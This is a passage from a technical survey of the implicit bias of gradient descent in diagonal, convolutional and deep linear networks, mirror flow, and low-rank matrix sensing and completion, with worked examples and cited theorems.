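Zhao and colleagues describe D⁺ as a distance that depends only on the initialisation, and V as a speed set by the data. If V is negative, w moves towards negative values and the distance is D⁻, the same integral taken from minus infinity to x₀. Dividing distance by speed gives a time for each coordinate, and the coordinate with the shortest time switches on first.

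The distance a coordinate has to travel to become positive, D⁺, usually differs from the distance to become negative, D⁻. For example, if the weights start at √2α, √2α and α, then μ₁, μ₂ and x₀ are all 1, so D⁺ is π/4 and D⁻ is 3π/4.

The full training path alternates between long waits and short bursts of learning. Zhao and colleagues describe it with a recursive algorithm that generalises the one for depth 2:

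1. For each coordinate at zero, divide the distance that remains by the current speed, and activate the coordinate with the shortest time.
2. Advance every inactive coordinate by its speed multiplied by that time.
3. Minimise the loss over the active coordinates, without letting those that were already nonzero change sign.
4. Recalculate the speeds from the new residuals and repeat until the data are fitted.

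The sign constraint holds because the burst of learning ends long before any coordinate can change sign. To change sign, a coordinate has to shrink back to its initial size and cross the region near zero, which takes a time of order 1/α at depth 3, whereas the duration of the burst does not depend on α.

The algorithm ends at a solution that minimises

Σ (D_i⁺ w_i⁺ + D_i⁻ w_i⁻),

where w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of w_i. This is a weighted sum of absolute values, and it equals the ordinary one, up to a constant factor, when all the distances are the same. At depth N the integrand has N − 1 square roots in place of two. The proof requires each coordinate to have a unique smallest starting weight and excludes ties in the activation times.

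The weights in this sum can change which inputs the model uses. For example, a depth-3 network is trained to satisfy 1.1w₁ + w₂ = 1.1. Each coordinate has three nearly equal starting weights, and those of the second coordinate are 20% larger than those of the first. The distances D⁺ are then close to 1 and 1/1.2. The weighted sum is about 1 for the solution (1, 0) and 0.92 for (0, 1.1), so training approaches (0, 1.1) as α goes to zero. At depth 2, the same 20% difference has no effect in the limit, and training approaches (1, 0).

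Zhao and colleagues give an example with four inputs and the equations

w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.7w₃ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ + 0.1w₃ + 0.7w₄ = 0.

The unweighted sum of absolute values is smallest at w₃ = 1.43 and w₄ = −0.20, with the other two weights at zero. Halving the weight on |w₁| moves the minimum to w₁ = 1 and w₄ = −0.71. Both solutions use two inputs, so the initialisation can change which inputs the network uses without making the solution less sparse.

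The theorem also covers a broader class of two-layer models, in which each w_i is a smooth function of its own weights with a saddle at zero. The distances are then the reciprocals of the largest and smallest curvatures at that saddle, in absolute value, and do not depend on where training starts. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the same four-input data with nonlinear functions for the coordinates, using high-precision arithmetic and starting weights of order 10⁻⁶⁰. The values at which training paused closely matched the algorithm's predictions.

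## Diagonal and convolutional networks trained to classify

In a fully connected network with one output, the limiting classifier is the same at every depth. If some connections are missing or several share one weight, depth can change the limiting classifier even with one output.

As in the fully connected case, training on separable data approaches a stationary point of the margin problem for the weights. In a diagonal network, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces the predictor w is N · Σ|w_i|^(2/N), so in terms of w the problem is to

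minimise Σ|w_i|^(2/N) subject to w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n,

where x_n is an input multiplied by its label. At depth 2 the objective is the sum of absolute values. From depth 3 on it is nonconvex and favours sparse predictors more strongly.

### Two local optima on one example

Gunasekar and colleagues point out that the problems for the weights and for w have the same global minimisers, but that a stationary point of the first need not be one of the second. For a diagonal network the two sets of conditions can be compared directly. Let a_l be the weight of coordinate i in layer l, and let z = Σ c_n x_n be the combination of support vectors in the stationarity conditions. Each a_l must equal z_i times the product of the coordinate's other weights. Multiplying by a_l gives a_l² = z_i w_i in every layer, so the coordinate's weights all have the same size, and wherever w_i is nonzero

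z_i = sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(2/N − 1).

Where w_i is zero, z_i can take any value. At depth 3 and above, these are also the stationarity conditions for w, up to a constant factor. At depth 2, the problem for w also requires |z_i| ≤ 1 wherever w_i is zero, which rules out the inactive coordinates that can trap the weights.

For the single example (2, 1) with label +1, the predictors with score 1 are (t, 1 − 2t). At depth 2 the penalty is 1 − t for t between 0 and ½, so it falls steadily towards the sparse solution (½, 0), whose direction is (1, 0). At depth 3 the penalty is t^(2/3) + (1 − 2t)^(2/3). It is 1 at (0, 1), rises to 1.08 at (0.1, 0.8), and then falls to 0.63 at (½, 0). Both ends are local minima, and t must reach about 0.29 before the penalty drops below its value at (0, 1). Greater depths also have two local minima, because making a zero coordinate slightly positive always raises the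 penalty by more than the resulting change in the other coordinate lowers it.

The margin theorem does not determine which of the two training reaches, but a direct calculation does. Suppose w_i = u_i³ with positive u_i, which is a depth-3 diagonal network whose layers start equal. Under gradient flow,

1/u₁ = 1/u₁(0) − 2s and 1/u₂ = 1/u₂(0) − s,

where s grows with time. The score goes to infinity when the first of these reciprocals reaches zero. If u₂ starts less than twice as large as u₁, training approaches (1, 0). If it starts more than twice as large, training approaches (0, 1). At exactly twice, u₂ stays twice u₁, and the direction is (1, 8), the costliest point between the two optima.

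Multiplying both starting weights by the same number does not change the outcome. At depth N the critical ratio is 2^(1/(N−2)), which is 1.41 at depth 4 and 1.09 at depth 10. At depth 2, u₁ grows like e^(2s) and u₂ like e^s, so every positive start leads to (1, 0).

### Convolutions are diagonal in the Fourier basis

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of its input. In the networks that Gunasekar and colleagues study, the D inputs lie on a circle, each filter has D weights, and hidden unit d computes

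h[d] = (1/√D) · Σ_k v[k] · x[(d + k) mod D],

where v is the filter. The last layer is an ordinary vector of D weights. Such a network can represent any linear predictor.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a sum of waves that go round the circle 0, 1, 2, … times. Its coefficients are

ŵ[k] = (1/√D) · Σ_p w[p] · e^(−2πikp/D).

Shifting a vector one place round the circle multiplies each of its Fourier coefficients by a complex number of size 1. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifts, so it also multiplies each coefficient by a single number, set by the filter. The coefficient ŵ[k] of the whole predictor is therefore the product of the k-th coefficients of the N layers, as in a diagonal network.

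The transform also preserves the sum of squares, so the total squared weight is the sum of the contributions from each frequency. Frequency k contributes at least N · |ŵ[k]|^(2/N), by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, and the smallest total squared weight that represents w is N · Σ|ŵ[k]|^(2/N). A full-width convolutional network is therefore biased toward predictors made of few frequencies.

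With two inputs, the Fourier coefficients are (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The example (2, 1) has coefficients 3/√2 and 1/√2, so the predictor that meets the margin constraint with the smallest penalty has only the first coefficient nonzero, which gives both inputs equal weight.

| Architecture | Best direction for (2, 1) | Other local optimum from depth 3 on |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (2, 1) | None |
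| Diagonal, depth 2 or more | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Full-width convolutional, depth 2 or more | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to a solution of the Fourier problem at depth 2, and to a stationary point of that problem at greater depths. They assume the same kinds of convergence as in their theorem for fully connected networks, and also that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. The result holds for almost every dataset and initialisation.

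### Other architectures and shorter filters

The Fourier argument is a special case of a general result by Yun and colleagues. In their formulation, an array M(x) multiplies the layers' weight vectors. Suppose that M(x) is a sum of terms, each a number (Sx)_j times a product of fixed vectors, one per layer, and that each layer's vectors are orthonormal. Then the numbers (Sx)_j are the singular values of M(x), up to sign or phase, and in the basis of the fixed vectors the network is a diagonal network with input Sx.

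During training, the network's linear predictor w approaches Sᵀρ, where ρ is a stationary point of the problem of minimising Σ|ρ_j|^(2/N) with every score at least 1. S is the identity for a diagonal network and the Fourier matrix for a full-width convolutional network. If a problem calls for sparsity after some other linear transformation, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing an architecture that has that transformation as its S.

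They also replace the assumption that the loss goes to zero with a condition on the initialisation. In the basis above, every component of the earlier layers must start with a larger magnitude than the same component of the last layer. Training conserves the differences between the squared magnitudes, so the earlier layers' components can never shrink to zero and leave a coordinate inactive. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies the condition with probability one. The theorem still assumes that the gradient converges in direction.

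Practical convolutional networks use filters much shorter than the input, which Gunasekar and colleagues left open. Yun and colleagues solved the case of two layers and a single example, without any convergence assumption beyond their condition on the start. A filter of width 1 only rescales the input, so the limit is the Euclidean direction x. With width 2, M(x) has two rows, x and a copy of x shifted by one place. Its top singular vectors combine the rows with equal weights, and the limiting direction is

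2x ± (x shifted left + x shifted right),

with a plus sign if x has a positive inner product with its shifted copy and a minus sign if the product is negative. The network smooths the example in the first case and sharpens it in the second.

For the input (2, 1, 0) with label +1, the limiting directions are as follows:

- width 1: (2, 1, 0)
- width 2: (5, 4, 3)
- width 3, the full width: (1, 1, 1)

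The middle direction does not maximise the margin for any commonly used norm. Sharing weights also weakens the guarantees for the weights themselves. Vardi and colleagues show that a depth-2 linear network with shared weights can approach a stationary point that is not a local optimum, even though every hidden unit receives a nonzero input.

### Initialisation scale against training accuracy

The margin theorems hold for every initialisation scale, but a large enough scale puts any homogeneous model in the kernel regime, where the bias is Euclidean if the initial kernel weights all inputs equally. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) resolved this apparent contradiction in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* for diagonal networks where w_i = u_i^N − v_i^N and every u_i and v_i starts at α.

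The tangent kernel stays nearly constant while the entries of w are small compared with α^N. With squared loss, w only has to reach a fixed size to fit the data, so a large α keeps the model in the kernel regime throughout training. With the exponential loss, reaching a training loss of ε requires scores of about log(1/ε), so as ε goes to zero, w must grow larger than α^N, however large α is. The limit is the Euclidean max-margin classifier if α goes to infinity before training time does, and a stationary point of the 2/N problem if training time goes to infinity first.

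The transition occurs when log(1/ε) is of order α^N. For the example (2, 1), the transition can be calculated exactly because the formulas for w from the squared-loss case hold for any loss. At depth 2 they give w₁ = 2α² sinh(2s) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(s), and the loss is e^(−(2w₁ + w₂)). The ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.5 in the kernel regime and falls to 0 in the sparse limit. The table shows the training loss at three intermediate ratios.

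| w₂/w₁ | Depth 2, α = 0.1 | Depth 2, α = 1 | Depth 2, α = 10 | Depth 3, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 10⁻²²⁹ | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 10⁻⁸⁹ | 10⁻⁸⁹³⁶ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷²⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁷²⁷⁵⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁶³ |

Gradient flow lowers the loss roughly like 1/t, so training cannot reach most of these values in practice. Greater depth helps, for the same reason as with squared loss. Moroshko and colleagues estimate that coming within δ of the sparse limit requires log(1/ε) to be α² times an exponential in 1/δ at depth 2, but only α^N times a polynomial in 1/δ at greater depth N. A smaller α also helps, but gradient flow then takes longer to leave the saddle point at zero.

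For general datasets, they let α go to infinity and ε to zero together, and write μ for the limit of α^N/log(1/ε).

- If μ is infinite, the classifier has the largest Euclidean margin.
- If μ is positive and finite, it minimises the squared-loss potential Q, with μ in place of α^N, among predictors with scores of at least 1.
- If μ is zero, it minimises the sum of absolute values.

The second and third results require a stability condition. Once training has left the kernel regime, every example that is not a final support vector must keep a score larger than the smallest score by a fixed factor. The condition matters because w depends on the gradients accumulated over training. An example that was a support vector only temporarily still contributes to that total, but the optimality conditions for Q allow contributions only from the final support vectors.

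### Trajectories in three dimensions

Moroshko and colleagues plotted the direction of w for several datasets of three examples in three dimensions. They divided each gradient by the loss, which let them reach extremely small losses. In the simplest dataset, the Euclidean and sparse solutions have the same support vectors. From a large initialisation at depth 2, w first went to the Euclidean solution, then moved along the minimisers of Q for decreasing μ and ended at the sparse solution. From a small initialisation, it moved more directly to the sparse solution.

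With α = 100, the classifier first visibly departed from the Euclidean solution at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰, and it got close to the sparse solution only when the loss had about four million zeros after the decimal point. With α = 1, getting equally close still required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. At ordinary scales and losses, the classifier was typically between these two solutions.

Other datasets did not follow this pattern. When several predictors tied for the smallest sum of absolute values, the one that training approached depended on α. When the support vectors changed during training, even trajectories from very large initialisations left the path of minimisers of Q. It is not known whether trajectories from still larger initialisations would stay on the path throughout.

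At depth 3, w went from a large initialisation to the Euclidean solution and stayed near the path for a while. It then moved towards the solution with the smallest Σ|w_i|^(2/3), while the path continued to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. On one of these datasets, a small initialisation led to a local rather than global optimum of the 2/3 problem. The theorem's sparse limit, for μ = 0, can therefore hold at depth 3 only when the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is also a stationary point of the 2/3 problem.

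### Mirror flow on separable data

Depth 2 and greater depths differ in this way because of how w depends on the accumulated gradient. Mirror flow is a generalisation of gradient flow that replaces w with a transformed version, the gradient of a convex potential φ:

d∇φ(w)/dt = −∇L(w),

where L is the training loss. The choice φ = ½‖w‖² gives ordinary gradient flow. The predictor of a diagonal network that starts with all its weights at α follows mirror flow with the potential Q, which at depth 2 is known as the hyperbolic entropy.

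In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024) proved that mirror flow with an exponential-tailed loss maximises a margin that depends only on the shape of the potential φ far from the origin. They describe this shape by taking the sets where φ(w) ≤ c, rescaling them to a common size and letting c go to infinity. The limiting set is the unit ball of a function they call the horizon function. The direction of w converges to that of the predictor that minimises the horizon function among those whose scores are all at least 1, if this minimiser is unique.

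Suppose the potential φ(w) is the sum of ψ(w_i) over all coordinates, where ψ is an even function. The horizon function is then proportional to the limit of η · ψ⁻¹(φ(w/η)) as η goes to zero. The hyperbolic entropy grows like |w_i| log|w_i| in each coordinate. Far from the origin, the logarithms are nearly equal across the nonzero coordinates, so the horizon function is the sum of absolute values. With ψ(w_i) = cosh(w_i) − 1, the coordinate with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, so the horizon function is the max-norm.

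The theorem requires the gradient of φ to grow without bound as w does. This holds for a diagonal network at depth 2, where the gradient grows like log|w_i|, so contributions from early in training eventually become negligible. From depth 3 on, each entry of the gradient stays bounded however large w becomes, and early contributions can have a lasting effect on the direction. Pesme and colleagues note that at every depth the horizon function of Q is the sum of absolute values, yet deeper diagonal networks approach stationary points of the 2/N problem, which can be different predictors.

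In May 2026, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory from linear predictors to the weights of homogeneous networks, including deep linear ones. They first found a conserved quantity. If the potential R is a sum of separate potentials R_l for the layers, the quantity

⟨W_l, ∇R_l(W_l)⟩ − R_l(W_l)

differs between neighbouring layers by a constant. For gradient flow it is half the squared norm of the layer. Using its total over the layers to measure the size of the weights, they extend Lyu and Li's theorem that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is small enough.

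They then show that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a margin problem for two families of potentials. For the hyperbolic entropy, the norm in the margin problem is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the potential (1/p)Σ|θ_i|^p + (λ/2)Σθ_i², with p ≥ 2, it is the p-norm.

In a two-layer network, let s_j be the output weight of hidden unit j multiplied by the norm of its input weights. The margin problem minimises Σ|s_j|^(1/2) for the hyperbolic entropy and Σ|s_j|^(p/2) for the other family. The exponent ½ agrees with the diagonal-network formula 2/N at N = 4, because the entropy acts as if each weight were itself built from products of two factors, so two layers behave like four. In an experiment with a three-unit teacher network and a student with 100 hidden units, the entropy left only a few units active, while p = 3 spread the weights over many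 more.

Training can again take extremely long to reach these limits. The hyperbolic entropy measures size by Σ√(θ_i² + λ), where λ is a parameter. This resembles the sum of absolute values only when the weights are large compared with √λ, which is 2α² in the depth-2 diagonal network. With P weights and N layers, Jacobs and Montúfar show that a time of order exp((√λ · P)^N) is enough for the two measures to agree up to a constant factor. For 1,000 weights in two layers, this is e¹⁰⁰ when λ = 10⁻⁴ but only e when λ = 10⁻⁶. They recommend λ = 1/P². When they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the choice of potential noticeably changed the distribution of the weights only when λ was small.

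## Recovering a matrix from a product of two factors

Training a depth-2 diagonal network from small weights favours predictors with few nonzero coordinates. If full matrices replace the diagonal ones, training favours low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values. It must then also find the singular vectors, whereas the architecture of a diagonal network fixes the coordinates.

The standard test problem is matrix sensing. An unknown d × d matrix W* has low rank, and the training data consist of m numbers

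y_i = ⟨A_i, W*⟩,

where the measurement matrices A_i are known and ⟨A, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training minimises half the sum of (⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i)². Each A_i acts as an input and each y_i as its label, and a good solution predicts the results of new measurements. In matrix completion, each measurement reads a single entry of W*. Predicting missing film ratings from known ones is an example. With fewer measurements than unknown entries, infinitely many matrices fit the data.

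Most theorems assume that W* is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. The model is then W = UUᵀ. If U is square, the model places no limit on the rank. Stacking two different factors into one taller U turns the general product into a problem of this kind. Gradient flow on U gives

dW/dt = −(GW + WG),

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. This is the depth-2 case of the equation for the product matrix.

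### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient flow from a very small full-rank start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which for positive semidefinite matrices is the sum of the eigenvalues. The precise conjecture is that if the end point has a limit as the initialisation scale goes to zero, and that limit fits the measurements, then no other positive semidefinite solution has a smaller nuclear norm.

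They proved the conjecture for starts of the form W = αI when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair. Symmetric matrices commute exactly when they share a full set of eigenvectors. In the basis of those eigenvectors, W stays diagonal throughout training, and its k-th eigenvalue is

λ_k = α e^(2s_k),

where s_k is the k-th eigenvalue of a weighted sum of the A_i. The eigenvalues therefore behave like the coordinates of a depth-2 diagonal network, and training approaches the smallest possible sum of eigenvalues as α shrinks.

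Measurement matrices for diagonal entries commute, but matrix completion usually involves off-diagonal entries too. For example, the measurement matrices for the entries W₁₂ and W₁₃ of a symmetric matrix do not commute. The solution then depends on the order in which the residuals change W, and the formula for λ_k fails. Gunasekar and colleagues expected this dependence to vanish for small initialisations because the residuals vary smoothly.

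Their experiments seemed to agree. Gradient descent on a square factor U, initialised close to zero, recovered a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. Gradient descent on W itself fitted the same measurements but did not recover the matrix. In an exhaustive grid of 3 × 3 completion problems with small initialisations, deviations from the minimum nuclear norm were small enough to be numerical error.

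The agreement was looser on the MovieLens data, with about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factored model had a nuclear norm 6% above the minimum and a lower test error than the minimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues noted that such gaps could come from the finite size of the initialisation, from numerical approximation or from a weakness in the conjecture. Li, Luo and Lyu later refuted the conjecture with a matrix completion counterexample in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020). They proposed instead that training raises the rank one step at a time.

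### One eigenvalue at a time

The steps are easiest to see when the data include every entry of W*. There is then only one solution, so the start cannot affect the end point, but it does affect the path. The gradient is W − W*. From the start W = αI, where α measures the product and not the single factors, W keeps the eigenvectors of W*. An eigenvalue σ of W whose target is μ obeys

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ),

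which has the solution

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

While σ is small, it grows like e^(2μt), so it takes about log(1/α)/(2μ) to reach order 1. For targets μ = 3 and μ = 1 with α = 10⁻⁶, these times are about 2.3 and 6.9.

| Time | Eigenvalue with target 3 | Eigenvalue with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
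| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

Between the two switches, W is nearly rank-one, with an effective rank of 1.04 at time 5. A larger initialisation makes the steps less distinct. With α = 0.1, the smaller eigenvalue has already reached 0.36 at time 0.8, when the larger one is at 2.4. Without the factorisation, the eigenvalues do not grow in separate steps. Gradient flow on W from zero gives σ(t) = μ(1 − e^(−t)), so the two eigenvalues keep a ratio of 3 to 1 throughout.

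When some entries are missing, this order can affect which matrix training finds. If a rank-one matrix fits the observed entries, training may reach it and stop before a second eigenvalue has grown.

A random initial W does not share the eigenvectors of W*, but early training aligns W with them. Let Q be the negative gradient at W = 0. While W is small, the residuals hardly change and U follows dU/dt = QU. Each gradient step therefore multiplies U by nearly the same matrix, I + ηQ, where η is the step size. This is power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. The component of U along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(μt), so the top eigenvector soon dominates. The approximation breaks down once W is large enough to change the residuals. A smaller initialisation gives the top eigenvector more time to dominate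 before then.

### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

Li, Luo and Lyu describe the rest of the path with an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It starts from W = 0 with an empty factor U and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the negative gradient at the current W and find its top eigenvector u, scaled to unit length.
2. If the top eigenvalue is zero or negative, stop.
3. Otherwise, append the column √ε u to U, where ε is very small. This adds εuuᵀ to W and raises its rank by one.
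4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 1.

Adding εuuᵀ lowers the loss in proportion to the top eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is not positive, adding a small positive semidefinite matrix cannot lower the loss, and because the loss is convex in W, the current matrix is a global minimiser.

Suppose the observed entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix are W₁₁ = 1 and W₁₂ = 2. At W = 0, the negative gradient has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), and its top eigenvector points along (1.28, 1). Gradient descent on a single column starts in this direction and converges to (1, 2). The product of this column and its transpose fits both observations and fills the missing entry with 4, so the algorithm stops at rank one. Gradient descent on W itself, starting from zero, would leave the missing entry at zero.

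The algorithm turns the direction in step 4, whereas Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an older greedy method, keeps each direction it finds and refits only the coefficients. In the example, the best multiple of the initial direction gives 1.86 and 1.45 for the two observed entries, so Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit needs a second component to fit them.

For gradient flow itself, Li, Luo and Lyu proved three results about the limit of small starts:

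- If Q has a unique, positive top eigenvalue and the start has a component along its eigenvector that does not become negligible as the scale shrinks, the path converges to the first round of the algorithm, after a shift in time.
- If that round ends at a matrix that fits the data, gradient flow ends there too. This requires the loss to be analytic, as squared error is, and the path of the first round to stay bounded. The 2 × 2 example meets these conditions.
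- From a random start, gradient flow has probability zero of ending at a saddle point. If no rank-one matrix fits, it must eventually leave the first resting point.

In later rounds, gradient flow leaves a resting point the way the algorithm does if the path comes close to that point, the point is a local minimum among matrices of its rank, and the path's remaining deviation has a lasting component along the top eigenvector of the new negative gradient. Li, Luo and Lyu argue, but did not prove, that these assumptions hold generically, as does the uniqueness of the top eigenvalue at each resting point. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview published in August, still presents the low-rank bias of small initialisation as expected by analogy with the vector case.

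One experiment tested the whole path on a 20 × 20 symmetric matrix of rank 3, with eigenvalues 17.4, 8.9 and 4.3 and about 30% of its entries revealed. The algorithm recovered the true matrix in three rounds. Gradient descent passed close to the same stationary points, and its path approached the algorithm's as the initialisation scale shrank. In a harder version with about 25% of the entries revealed, the algorithm again recovered the matrix fully. Nuclear-norm minimisation and Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit did worse than gradient descent from a small initialisation.

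The start may have to be extremely small for close agreement. In the first round, the proved bound on the distance between the two paths shrinks like the initial norm of W raised to the power

(μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of Q. Missing entries had brought these eigenvalues close together in the experiment, at 6.23 and 5.41, although the largest eigenvalue of the true matrix was twice the next. The power is then 0.06, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a start about 10¹⁶ times smaller. The actual distance may fall faster than the bound. A cheaper way to approximate the limit is to start from a small rank-one matrix along the top eigenvector of Q. In the experiments, this came much closer to the limiting path than a random full-rank start of the same size.

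### Recovery from random measurements

Stronger guarantees hold when the measurements treat all low-rank matrices nearly alike. The measurements have the restricted isometry property of rank r with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖Z‖_F² ≤ (1/m) Σ ⟨A_i, Z⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖_F²

for every matrix Z of rank at most r. Measurement matrices with independent Gaussian entries have this property with high probability once m exceeds a constant times dr/δ². Matrix completion never has it while an entry is missing, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is the missing one has rank one and gives zero for every measurement.

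If the restricted isometry property holds at rank 2r with δ below 1, only one matrix of rank at most r can fit the data. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero, which the property allows only if the matrices are equal. The property also keeps the gradient close to what it would be if every entry were observed. For a low-rank Z, the average of ⟨A_i, Z⟩A_i acts like Z, so the averaged gradient is close to W − W* while W stays close to low rank. When every entry is observed, the path passes only through matrices whose rank is approximately the target's or lower, and so does any path that stays near it.

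In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) turned this argument into the first of three recovery theorems. In all three, α is the scale of each individual factor.

| Theorem | Model | Start | Error bound shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and Zhang | UUᵀ, square U | α times an orthonormal matrix | α^(1/2) |
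| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | UUᵀ, any sufficient width | α times a Gaussian matrix | α^(21/16) |
| Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie | VWᵀ, any sufficient width | α times Gaussian matrices | α^(3/5) |

The last bound is on the largest singular value of the error, and the others are on its Frobenius norm. With Gaussian measurements, each theorem requires a number of measurements proportional to the matrix dimension times the square of the true rank, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the target's singular values are. This number does not depend on the width of the factors, so adding parameters by widening them does not require more data.

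Li, Ma and Zhang's bound holds from about κ log(d/α)/η to 1/(η√(dκα)) training steps, where η is the step size and κ is the ratio of the target's largest to smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants, the range is 28/η to 10,000/η steps, which is wide enough to make careful early stopping unnecessary. The recovered matrix is also the solution of least nuclear norm, so the theorem confirms the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues in this setting. For the same reason, experiments with enough random measurements cannot show whether training prefers low nuclear norm or low rank.

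Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, extended the result to random starts and to every factor width from the true rank upwards. They divide training into three phases:

- **Alignment.** U follows power iteration, and its leading directions turn towards those of the target. The weights are still small, so the test error hardly changes.
- **Leaving the saddle.** The aligned components grow geometrically until the weakest is about as large as its target.
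- **Refinement.** The error falls geometrically to a floor that depends on α.

Extra width shortens the alignment phase because a wider random matrix starts at a smaller angle to the target's directions. Reducing the initialisation scale α tenfold lowers the error bound about twentyfold and adds only a fixed number of steps.

How small α must be depends strongly on the target. When U is square or wider, the sufficient bound on α includes the factor (2κ_U²)^(−6κ_U²), where κ_U is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the target's factor. This is 1/64 when κ_U is 1, but about 2 × 10⁻²² when κ_U is 2. If U is square and starts orthonormal, the bound avoids this factor, and α only has to be below a constant times the target factor's smallest nonzero singular value divided by κ_U²d. The quadratic dependence on rank may also be stronger than necessary. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi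 noted in 2022 that every theorem for a nonconvex method had at least quadratic dependence, although numerical evidence suggested that it was linear.

General rectangular matrices require two separate factors, which can become unbalanced. Gradient flow conserves the difference VᵀV − WᵀW, but gradient descent with finite steps does not. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, found that the imbalance stays almost constant when every entry is known, whereas with random measurements it grows at first and then levels off at a small value. They prove that it stays small enough for recovery, particularly in the directions that the target does not use, so the loss needs no extra term to keep the factors balanced. *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (2026) studies a loss that includes such a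 term.

The theorem requires a very small initialisation scale α. For a 100 × 100 target with largest singular value 1 and square factors, one part of the bound on α is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, before unspecified constants. At that scale, the initial weights would have a variance of about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. Another part of the bound shrinks exponentially as the target's singular values become more unequal. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary.

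### The pattern of observed entries

Matrix completion lies outside these theorems, and its outcome depends on which entries are observed. Suppose we observe only the diagonal entries, 3 and 1, of a 2 × 2 matrix and fit it with W = AB. Each W_ij is the inner product of row a_i of A and column b_j of B, so the loss involves only a₁·b₁ and a₂·b₂, and the two pairs train independently. From a small random initialisation, a₁ and b₁ grow towards a common vector of length √3, and a₂ and b₂ towards a common vector of length 1. Both missing entries therefore end near √3 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two common vectors. This angle depends on the random initialisation, however small its scale.

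The eigenvalues of every such solution are nonnegative and add up to 4, the smallest possible nuclear norm. A rank-one solution exists, with √3 in both missing entries, but training reaches it only if the two random directions lie on the same line. Greedy Low-Rank Learning also does not find it. Its first round starts exactly along the first axis and converges to the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0, which is a saddle point even among rank-one matrices. The generic assumptions exclude this case. The second round ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, while gradient flow from a random start usually ends elsewhere.

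In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) explain such differences with a graph. Each row and column is a vertex, and each observed entry is an edge joining its row to its column. The data are connected if this graph is connected, ignoring rows and columns with no observed entries. Otherwise the factors split into groups that train independently. Their main examples add one observation at a time to a 3 × 3 matrix.

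| Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Connected | Least nuclear norm | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, ? | 3, ?, ? | ?, ?, 5 | No | No | No |
| 1, 2, ? | 3, 4, ? | ?, ?, 5 | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, ? | 3, 4, ? | 6, ?, 5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two columns show which property the trained solution had. In the top example, the upper-left block is connected on its own, so low-rank learning fills its gap with 6, which makes the block rank one. This gives the block a nuclear norm of 7.1, whereas filling the gap with 1 would give 5. The separate entry 5 adds another 5 to the nuclear norm and, from a random start, raises the rank to 2. The solution therefore reaches neither the minimum nuclear norm of 10 nor the minimum rank of 1.

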